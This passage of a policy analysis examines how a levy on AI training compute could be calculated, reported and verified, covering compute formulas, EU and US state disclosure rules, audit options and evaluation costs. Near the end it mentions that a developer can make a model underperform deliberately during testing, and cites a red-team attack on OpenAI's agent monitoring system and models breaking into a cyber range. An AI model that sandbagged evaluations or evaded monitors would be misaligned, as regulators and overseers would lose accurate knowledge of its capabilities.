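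A running total makes sense for a threshold. Cooley points out that under the state wording, later training could take a model over 10^26 even if the original run didn't. But a running total would be a bad basis for an annual bill, because it would charge for the same compute more than once. Suppose a developer uses 2.6 units in the first year and adds 0.5 in each of the next two. The running totals are 2.6, 3.1 and 3.6, so charging for the total every year would bill 9.3 units over three years, even though the developer used only 3.6. At $28 million a unit, it would pay $260 million instead of $101 million.

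Charging only for each year's new operations solves this too. It also removes the need to decide when an updated model has become a new one, which Erben and colleagues say is increasingly difficult. But a developer would pay nothing for an old model it had stopped training, even if evaluators still had reason to test it.

Sometimes another company makes the updates. For example, *Thomson* (2026), whose full title mentions "continual learning of frontier models", describes a team that took an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and changed the values it expressed. The team then trained it on private data and used reinforcement learning to improve its research skills.

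Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3.0 units, a modification that used 0.9 would leave the company outside the rules, and one that used 1.1 would bring it in. When a developer builds on existing weights (the numbers a model has learned), the Commission also counts the compute used to train them, so the company's total could be 4.1 units. Under a levy that copied both rules, going from 0.9 to 1.1 units would raise the company's bill from nothing to about $115 million.

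Recital 109 of the EU AI Act limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification. A levy could likewise cover only the modification, charging $25 million for 0.9 units or $31 million for 1.1. California and New York already apply a version of this principle by defining a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

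## How training compute is estimated

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run from figures they record, such as how many chips they used and how much text the model was trained on, rather than counting the operations directly. The European Commission lets providers choose any method that is accurate enough, and an annex to its guidelines describes two, one based on the chips and the other on the model.

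### From chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four quantities to get training compute, C:

C = N × L × H × U

The table gives values for an invented run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | 100,000 |
| L | Time in use, in seconds | 7,776,000 (90 days) |
| H | Peak speed of each chip, in operations per second | 989 trillion |
| U | Utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve | 40% |

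The result is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate the operations for each period and add them. If the developer uses several kinds of chip, H is their weighted average.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues report that language models typically achieve 20% to 60% of peak speed during training. An outsider who knew everything else about the invented run could therefore only estimate its compute as between 1.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

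A developer can measure its own utilisation by comparing the number of tokens (chunks of text) the run processes each second with the most its chips could process at full speed. That maximum is calculated from the number of operations per token, which comes from the model's design, so a developer that puts the resulting utilisation into the hardware formula is largely repeating the second method. The annex doesn't specify how to measure utilisation. Some monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is running far below its peak speed.

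The annex's examples rely on assumed utilisation. Training Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 H100 hours. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 operations, and at 35% it would be 4.6 × 10^23. For Model B, an image generator, the same change would lower the total from 1.1 × 10^23 to 7.6 × 10^22, below the 10^23 threshold above which the guidelines generally treat such a model as general-purpose.

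### From the model and its training data

The architecture method counts the operations a model performs on each piece of training data. For some large, dense transformers, the annex gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. P is the number of parameters, the values the model learns. D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One model in the annex was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D was about 10 trillion.

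The 6 in the standard formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first runs forwards to make a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter: one to multiply a number by the parameter and one to add the result to a running total. The model then runs backwards, which takes about four more: two to work out how the parameter should change, and two to pass information about the prediction's error to earlier layers. If a developer freezes some parameters during later training, there is no need to work out how those parameters should change. They take four operations instead of six, so the formula overstates their share of the compute by half.

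The formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations for a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. This is close to the hardware estimate because the model's figures are consistent with each other. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average for 23 real models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods.

One study suggests combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower figure. If one method gave 3 × 10^26 and the other 6 × 10^26, the harmonic mean would be 4 × 10^26, compared with 4.5 × 10^26 for an ordinary average. The same study recommends that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, which is simpler and reveals less about how a company trains its models.

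Applying the second formula to Model H casts doubt on the annex's figure of 6.6 × 10^23 operations. With 1 billion parameters, the model would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use that many. The largest dataset the annex gives for any of its other models is 36 trillion tokens. Even with that much data, Model H's utilisation would have been about 16%. Either the chips ran much further below their peak than the Commission assumed, or they spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

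The formula also omits some of the computation for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others in the same passage. The omitted computation grows with the length of the passage. The omission made little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because only about 5% of its training was on very long texts. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

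To exclude cases where attention would matter, a footnote in the annex limits the formula to models with significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens they take in at once. This excludes almost nothing, because even for a model that takes in a million tokens, the threshold is only a little over 83,000 parameters. The footnote probably should have referred to the width of the model's layers, which is much smaller than the parameter count.

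### Sparse models

Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the common mixture-of-experts design, the model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". The formula still works as an approximation if P includes only the active parameters.

Suppose the invented model has 2 trillion parameters in total but uses 500 billion for each token. The correct estimate is still 3.0 × 10^26. Using all 2 trillion would give 1.2 × 10^27, four times as much. This is an easy mistake because the annex defines P as the total number of parameters. It gives the formula only for dense models, where the total and active numbers are the same. The hardware method avoids the problem because the chips perform no operations for the experts that a token skips.

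### Low-precision arithmetic

The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so the architecture formula doesn't need a term for precision. The hardware formula does depend on precision, because a chip's peak speed typically doubles when a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

The 989 trillion operations a second in the invented run is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. The peak for 8-bit numbers is twice as high, so if the developer had used them and still achieved 40% of peak, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^26 operations. The utilisation figure must be measured against the same peak it is multiplied by. If an engineer measured 40% against the 16-bit peak and someone else multiplied it by the 8-bit peak, the estimate would be twice the true number.

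Real training runs often mix number formats. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, so Erben and colleagues advise using the precision of those multiplications and ignoring the rest. When a chip trains one model in 16 bits while running another in 8, current tools can't measure each job's utilisation separately. In that case, they recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, even though this may overstate the total. A regulator deciding which models to examine might accept that error, but a company paying by the operation would have good reason to object.

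Some experimental designs go further and replace most multiplications with simpler one-bit operations. The study suggests that one of these, BitNet, could reduce the 6 in the formula to about 0.16. But that figure comes from dividing 6 by the energy saved per operation, so it measures energy use and doesn't fit a rule that counts all operations equally.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model may write many attempts at a problem, and then train on only some of them. Writing an attempt requires only the forward calculation, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on it takes the usual six. If G is the number of tokens the model generates and D the number it trains on, a better approximation for this stage is:

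C ≈ 6 × P × D + 2 × P × G

Suppose the invented model writes 40 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 10 trillion of them. Training takes 3 × 10^25 operations and writing the attempts takes 4 × 10^25, for a total of 7 × 10^25. The original formula misses more than half of this total if D is 10 trillion. If D is 40 trillion, it gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is about 70% too high. The longer formula leaves out the operations of any model that scores the attempts, and it becomes less accurate when attempts are very long.

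The hardware method includes all this work automatically, but utilisation is much lower during reinforcement learning and harder to guess. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a related chip with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. A month of reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips could therefore take from 2.6 × 10^24 to 5.1 × 10^25 operations, calculated from the 16-bit peak speed. Using the 40% from the invented pre-training run would give 1.0 × 10^26, twice the top of that range.

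Errors in estimating the compute used after pre-training used to matter less, because that compute was a small share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. Developers then found ways to get large improvements from reinforcement learning and began to use much more compute for it. OpenAI probably used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model.

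Few companies explain how they divide their compute. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used 10 times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio doesn't give a total without the Grok 3 figure. It also matters whether xAI was comparing operations or hours of chip time, since chips perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning.

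### The 30% margin

The Commission asks for an estimate that the provider judges to be accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A provider that reports 3.0 × 10^26 should therefore believe the true number is between 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26. It must document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain they are. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training is complete.

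The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so it isn't symmetrical around the true one. If the true figure were 3.0 × 10^26 operations, any report from about 2.3 × 10^26 to 4.3 × 10^26 would be within the margin. A provider could also report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25, which would place the model below a 10^25 threshold it had in fact crossed, and still be within the guidelines' margin.

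Changing Model H's utilisation from 50% to 35% lowers the estimate by 30%, so that assumption alone can use up the whole margin. Counting all the parameters of the hypothetical sparse model produces an error far outside the margin. The guidelines also take into account what the provider honestly believes, so a wrong figure alone doesn't show that the provider ignored them.

### When developers disclose nothing

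Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most frontier models from much less information. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group prefers the architecture formula when a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Otherwise it uses the hardware method, and usually has to assume a utilisation of 30% to 50%. It records fine-tuning compute separately, so its totals don't necessarily match those that a law would require.

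If there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute the model would have needed to get its scores, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

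This method overestimates compute when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, because the model scores better than others trained with the same compute. A levy based on that estimate would charge the developer for operations it never performed. The group doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include many of the models a levy would most need to cover. These models do extra computation while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

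The group's estimates for four models released in 2025 show how varied the evidence is:

| Model | Estimated operations | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Public statements from xAI |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available chips and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |

Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true number is within a factor of three of the estimate. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, although the reasoning behind it suggests a narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even that range includes the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, so the model could be above or below it.

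The figure of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 comes from statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The group also estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. To reach 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the chips would have had to average about 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the group's usual range of 30% to 50%, or do some of the work at lower precision. The usual range would give a total of 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26.

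Estimates based on cost can also differ from those based on benchmark scores. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's pre-training cost around $200 million, about two-fifths of its estimate for training Grok 4. If each operation cost the same for both models, GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times the estimate from its benchmark scores.

Companies occasionally give useful hints about training compute. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From remarks like this about cost, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. This range places the model above the EU's threshold and probably below the American one, but its upper bound is nine times its lower bound.

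A summary that Epoch AI was still publishing in September 2026 listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Some later models have probably used more compute, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That gives only an approximate value for N. Assuming a run of two to four months, utilisation of 30% to 50%, and either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, the highest estimate of training compute would be almost seven times the lowest.

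## How developers report training compute and how the figure can be checked

Developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can work out, so a compute levy would have to start from figures that developers report. The EU already requires them to record training compute and provide the figure on request, but California and New York don't ask for it.

### What developers must disclose

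According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the EU AI Act requires providers who notify the Commission that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations to include the information needed to demonstrate this. A provider could do so without knowing the model's final total.

The Act's drafters expected early notice because developers reserve large amounts of compute before they start training (*Recital 112*, part of the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit chips to a run, between a few days and two weeks before it begins. By then the developer has chosen the number of chips, estimated their utilisation from smaller experiments, and planned a minimum and maximum length for the run. It won't know exactly how much compute the run used until training ends, typically two to six months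 later. A levy could use a forecast based on the planned figures for a provisional bill, then correct the bill after training.

The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, even for most general-purpose models below the threshold. The documentation must include training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request but don't have to publish it. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

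Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. It may have needed that power, since an official quoted in March in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said larger providers were hesitant to share information, even a summary of training data that the Act requires.

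The Commission may not be able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand compute figures for a levy, because it can use that power only to assess compliance with the Act. If a separate law created the levy, that law would need to include its own power to demand the figures.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists what frontier developers must put in their transparency reports, including the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Neither list includes training compute. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same lists. By publishing a report, a developer indicates that its model used more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. Both laws also prohibit materially false statements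 about catastrophic risk, but this prohibition might not cover a false statement about compute.

From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with New York's new AI office. Section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, requires the statement to identify the developer and its offices, main owners and contacts. This list doesn't include a compute figure either, but the office can require other information, so it could ask for one. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes, whereas an annual compute levy would need new figures every year.

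The penalty for false information in the statement is $1,000 a day until the developer corrects it, or $365,000 for a full year. A developer that hid 10^25 operations from a levy with a hypothetical rate of $28 million per 10^26 operations would save $2.8 million, almost eight times a full year's penalty. The office can also impose a penalty equal to the assessments owed, which would be a much stronger deterrent if it applied to the developer's full bill.

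President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the US federal government if they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

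### Checks on what developers report

A developer could cheat by reporting too few operations for a model that regulators know about, or by not reporting a training run at all. Erben and colleagues review several ways to catch each kind of cheating. They were writing about a compute threshold, and some of the checks that would work for one are too imprecise for calculating a charge.

The easiest check is for the regulator to ask for the inputs to both the hardware and architecture estimates of a model's compute and see whether the two totals agree. This would catch careless errors and figures that someone had changed in one place but not another. It would miss false figures that are consistent with each other, because a developer that halved both the number of chips and the number of training tokens in its report would get two matching totals, each half the true one.

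Honest estimates can also differ by up to a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch as evidence of a breach only if it was implausibly large, such as more than a factor of ten. That margin may be acceptable for a threshold. But if a developer reported 10^26 operations and the other method gave 5 × 10^26, the charge would differ by $112 million at the hypothetical rate, even though the mismatch is well below a factor of ten.

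Energy use provides a third estimate. Suppose each chip in the invented run of 100,000 H100s drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Over 90 days the run would use about 300 gigawatt-hours. If the developer claimed to have used only 50,000 chips, its electricity bills would show about twice the energy use that claim implies. But electricity use only shows roughly how many chips were running and for how long, so the regulator would still have to estimate utilisation. The AI Act also allows a provider that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from training compute, and checking the compute figure against that estimate would be circular.

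In the EU, the Commission can already ask model providers for all of these figures when checking compliance with the AI Act. Those figures come from the developer, so the Commission would have to get independent evidence from someone else.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep records for billing and performance monitoring. These records show how many chips a customer had, how they were connected and how long the customer used them. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks suggests a large training run. The cloud company can then estimate the number of operations with the hardware formula, or more precisely from the data moving between chips. Either estimate is only an upper limit for any one run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

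Cloud records would show if a developer had reported only half the chips it rented. They are less useful if the developer splits its training among several cloud companies, and much less useful if it owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. Google, for example, would be confirming its own report. The law is also an obstacle, because Article 91 applies to the provider of the model, not to the company that rents it chips, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to support their reports. Honest developers would probably volunteer first, but a levy could encourage others by charging developers more if they have no independent evidence.

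To find unreported training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Biden's order included a limited version of this requirement for foreign customers. Identifying customers would help regulators find developers that should be paying the levy, but it wouldn't establish how much they owe.

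A register of large computing clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. The same order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Regulators could add to the register using chip sales and public announcements, or look for undeclared clusters using satellite images and energy data. The register would show who could have trained a large model, but not whether they did, and a developer could stay off it by using several smaller clusters. All of this information except the public announcements would require new reporting duties or intelligence work, and collecting it outside the EU would require other governments' cooperation.

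Regulators can test a model that is already on the market without any of this information, and estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does. These estimates are rough, so they could expose a developer that claimed to have used a hundredth of the true amount but would miss smaller lies. A developer can also make a model perform badly on purpose during testing. To test the model more closely than ordinary customers can, regulators need a power to demand access, like the one Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office.

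If a developer reports false figures that agree with each other, an employee may be the only one who can expose them, because staff know which figures are false. They might also know that managers relabelled part of a training run as a failed experiment. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for doing so. But regulators can't count on an employee coming forward, and staff may also miss an honest mistake.

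California's whistleblower protections are less well suited to a levy. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and underpaying a levy set by a different law would be neither. It also covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineers and accountants who know how much compute a run used might not qualify.

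### What technology can confirm

Ideally, the chips would keep a record that the developer couldn't alter. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips log their own activity, and inspectors check the logs and track the chips from factory to data centre. This could catch underreported and undeclared training runs. In 2025 they wrote that the technology was not yet available, and that governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers would have to work together to use it everywhere.

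The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic about the near future. It lists the amount of compute, and how a company divides it between training and running models, among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. Some of its methods, such as audits, need access to the company and a degree of trust. Others depend on hardware:

- Confidential computing, available on the newest chips, lets a developer and an outsider run code that both have inspected on data that neither reveals to the other. This could let an auditor calculate a training total from the developer's logs without reading them, but the auditor would still need to know that the logs were genuine.
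- Tamper-detecting meters, added to existing data centres, could record how much power the chips used and how they communicated. They can't establish what the chips were calculating.
- Future chips could confirm any property of a calculation without revealing the rest of it. This would be enough for a compute levy, but a sufficient share of the world's chips would have to have the feature.

Experts disagree about whether hardware checks could ever be reliable enough for rival governments to trust. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossibility. A levy within one country could work with less reliable checks, because the tax authority only has to make cheating too risky for a large company to try, not withstand a foreign intelligence service. Audits with real penalties do this for other taxes, and a compute levy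 could probably rely on them long before hardware checks were ready.

### One cluster, many uses

Meters and cloud records are better at confirming how much a cluster worked than what it worked on. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100 chips for a year at 40% utilisation. They perform about 12.5 × 10^26 operations, which the developer divides like this:

| Work | Operations, in units of 10^26 |
|---|---|
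| Training model X | 3.1 |
| Training model Y | 1.2 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 |
| Answering customers' requests | 5.2 |
| **Total** | **12.5** |

An inspector could count a developer's chips and check from electricity bills that they ran all year. Total compute would still depend on how heavily the chips were used, but the developer would find it hard to hide a tenth of them. To confirm that model X used 3.1 units of compute, the inspector would need to know what every group of chips was doing throughout the year. The developer's own job logs may be the only record of this.

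A charge per model gives the developer a reason to alter those logs. Suppose the levy applies to every model that used more than 10^26 operations, at $28 million per 10^26. The developer would owe about $120 million for X and Y together. If it logged 0.3 units of Y's training under X, Y would fall to 0.9 units and escape the charge, and the bill would drop to $95 million. A charge on the whole firm's training compute would still come to about $120 million, because it wouldn't depend on which model the compute was for.

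The firm-wide charge doesn't define what counts as training, so the developer could still save $28 million by relabelling one unit of X's training as a failed experiment or as work for customers. Reinforcement learning makes it easier to relabel training as customer work, because a model writing practice attempts does much the same calculation as one answering customers, and meters may not be able to distinguish them.

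Charging for all computation on the cluster would remove both incentives, but it would no longer be a charge on training, because developers would also pay for serving customers. For a developer with many customers, it might be closer to a charge on revenue. A levy on training is therefore easiest to check when it covers the whole firm and exempts as little work as possible, even if some exemptions are sensible for other reasons.

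### The confidentiality objection

Developers treat training compute as a trade secret because it helps rivals work out how a model was built. A rival that knows the total and can guess the number of parameters can use the architecture formula to calculate the amount of training data. Details of clusters are sensitive too. The UN board warns that even basic information about the location and capacity of computing could reveal strategic secrets, and a regulator holding such details for every developer would be an attractive target for hackers.

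The usual reply is that developers can report to the regulator without telling the public, as companies do with their tax returns. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for handling secrets in AI Act cases. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, but only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get the full files. If any of them take a job with the company during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must tell the European Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the files. The Commission could adapt these rules for a developer that wanted to challenge how a levy had treated its rivals.

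New York might have to add some protection for the compute figures developers report. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests, but not the disclosure statement, where the office would probably ask for compute. A developer would have to rely on the state's general exemption for trade secrets to keep its figure confidential.

A developer's bill can also reveal how much compute its competitors used. In the earlier example, developer A's bill was $28 million, one-third of the $84 million total. A knows that it used 1 unit, so it can work out that the total was 3 units and that developer B used 2. With five developers, each could work out only the combined compute of the other four, but that might still be informative if three of them were small. Charging by broad bands of compute would make these calculations less precise.

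If developers' compute figures are kept secret, Epoch AI and other outside researchers can't point out errors in them, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to find the errors itself. The regulator could publish each developer's compute band and the method used to determine it, which would reveal little to rivals but let outsiders spot a developer in an implausibly low band.

### Oil receivers and missing reports

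The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds have relied on self-reporting for decades. They pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance doesn't cover the damage. The main fund, set up under a 1992 convention, collects money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Member states decide how much to raise, and each company pays a fixed sum per tonne. The convention adds together the oil received by associated companies in the same country, so a large receiver can't avoid paying by splitting itself up.

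The receivers report their tonnage to their own governments, which pass the figures on to the fund. The fund then bills the companies directly. The system has raised enough to pay compensation for major spills, including the *Prestige* tanker spill off Spain in 2002. But some governments have sent their reports late or not at all, in some cases for years, and the fund can't easily bill companies that haven't been reported to it.

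When the total to be raised is fixed, missing reports make everyone else pay more. Suppose developers with 25 units of compute between them must raise $84 million, or $3.36 million a unit. If a developer with 5 units doesn't report, the others pay $4.2 million a unit, 25% more. This gives honest developers a reason to turn in a rival they suspect of cheating, though they may not know enough to prove it.

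The oil conventions make a member state that doesn't report liable for any loss this causes the main fund. A supplementary fund, which some states have joined for extra cover, can refuse compensation for spills in a state with missing reports. Neither approach would suit AI very well. A compute levy would probably deal with companies directly rather than through governments, and refusing to evaluate the models of a developer that hadn't reported would harm the public. Tax authorities have a better remedy. If a company doesn't file, they estimate what it owes, and the company has to prove them wrong. An evaluation fund could do the same, using the highest plausible estimate so that a developer would never save money by not reporting.

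Oil is also easier to check than compute. Shipping papers, customs forms and port records document a tanker's cargo, and many of them are made by people with no stake in the receiver's bill. Even so, some reports go missing. A compute levy would need an equivalent to port records, and cloud companies' billing data may be the closest available.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has extra rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission recovers the cost of supervising them through an annual fee, which it divides according to their numbers of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A levy that used training compute both to decide which developers were covered and to calculate what they owed would work in much the same way.

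The platforms publish their own user numbers, but companies can count in different ways. Someone who opens an app on a phone and a laptop might count as one user or two. For the first fees, the Commission used the same method for all the platforms and explained it in each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. One of TikTok's objections was that the Commission had used flawed outside estimates of its user numbers.

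The EU's General Court ruled for the companies on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had adopted the counting method in the wrong legal form. The court held that the method was an essential part of calculating the fee, and that the Digital Services Act required the Commission to adopt it in a delegated act rather than in individual billing decisions. It annulled those decisions in cases T-55/24 and T-58/24, without ruling that the companies owed nothing, and kept their effects in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

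A compute levy based on the Commission's guidelines could have the same weakness. The guidelines' rules for counting compute could change a bill by tens of millions of dollars, but they aren't binding. Providers can argue that the Act means something else, and a developer with a large bill would have a strong incentive to do so in court.

The ruling depended on the wording of the Digital Services Act, so it doesn't prohibit every charge based on guidelines, and a new levy law could give the Commission more freedom. Putting the counting rule in the law itself or in a delegated act would still be safer. Article 53(5) of the AI Act already lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate the compute in their technical documentation, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power. A levy could adopt a method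 set under this power, though its own law would have to say so.

New York's financial regulator could face a similar challenge if it divided its costs among developers by training compute and explained the rule for counting compute only in informal guidance. It could reduce that risk by using the new office's power to make formal rules.

Binding rules take longer to change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, have three months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, and can extend that by another three. In that time, a developer could finish a training run using a method the counting rule doesn't mention. The levy law could deal with this by counting any new kind of training by default until the Commission exempts it.

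## Whether evaluation work grows with training compute

Even if regulators could check every developer's compute, they would still need a reason to charge for it. One possible reason is that larger training runs make more work for evaluators. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers should pay the costs they cause.
2. The more compute a developer uses to train a model, the more that model costs to evaluate.
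3. So developers should pay in proportion to their training compute.

New York already makes large developers pay for their own oversight, which applies the idea that developers should pay the costs they cause. That idea is harder to apply to shared costs, because no single company causes the expense when evaluators build one test and use it on ten companies' models.

The argument also depends on evaluation costs rising in proportion to training compute, not just increasing with it. If evaluating a model cost $2 million plus $100,000 for every 10^26 operations in its training, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $2.1 million to evaluate, and one trained with 10^27 would cost $3 million. A levy at a flat rate per operation would charge ten times as much for the larger model, although evaluating it would cost only 43% more.

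### The parts of an evaluation

The evaluation workload is the staff time, expert time, test building and computing needed to evaluate a model to a given standard. Its parts have different causes:

| Part of the work | What it mainly depends on | Direct link to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests for each risk area | Number of risk areas; capability of the best models | None |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Number of releases; capability | None |
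| Running the tests | Number and length of runs; price of using the model | Partial |
| Expert time and human baselines | Number and difficulty of tasks | None |
| Testing safeguards | Number of different safeguard systems | None |
| Writing up | Number of releases | None |

Drawing out a model's full ability means finding the setup in which it performs best. A human baseline is the result people achieve on the same task, which evaluators compare with the model's.

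Running the tests is the only part of evaluation whose cost is directly linked to training compute, and it may be a small part of the total. Computing makes up about 7% of IFP's proposed budget for CAISI, so doubling the cost of running every test would raise the total by about 7%. That budget is for one agency, and an evaluator that ran more tests with fewer staff would spend a larger share on computing.

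Qualified people are harder to find than computing power. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU's AI Office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The time people spend on an evaluation doesn't depend much on the size of the training run. The attack by METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring system took six person-weeks, and it would presumably have taken about as long if OpenAI had trained the model behind its agents on half as much data.

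### Building a test and running it

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

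Running models on AISI's cyber range was cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run. The medians for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, were 42.6 hours and $429. The newer model broke in on all 12 of its runs and the older one on all 11 that finished. If each model's average cost was close to its median, these 23 runs cost less than $7,000 in total.

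That figure covers only the use of the models, not the hardware that hosted the network or the staff who studied what the models did. The range was also simpler than most company networks, because it had no human defenders, cloud services or real users. Adding these would make a range more expensive to build and might make each run longer.

An earlier contract gives a rough idea of construction costs. DSIT's *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* (2025) records a payment of £999,600 for simulated company networks. The supplier also had to prove that each task was solvable, write grading software and provide human baselines. At $1.30 to the pound, the contract cost about as much as 7,700 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The contract did not cover Zero Energy, which AISI built later and made harder.

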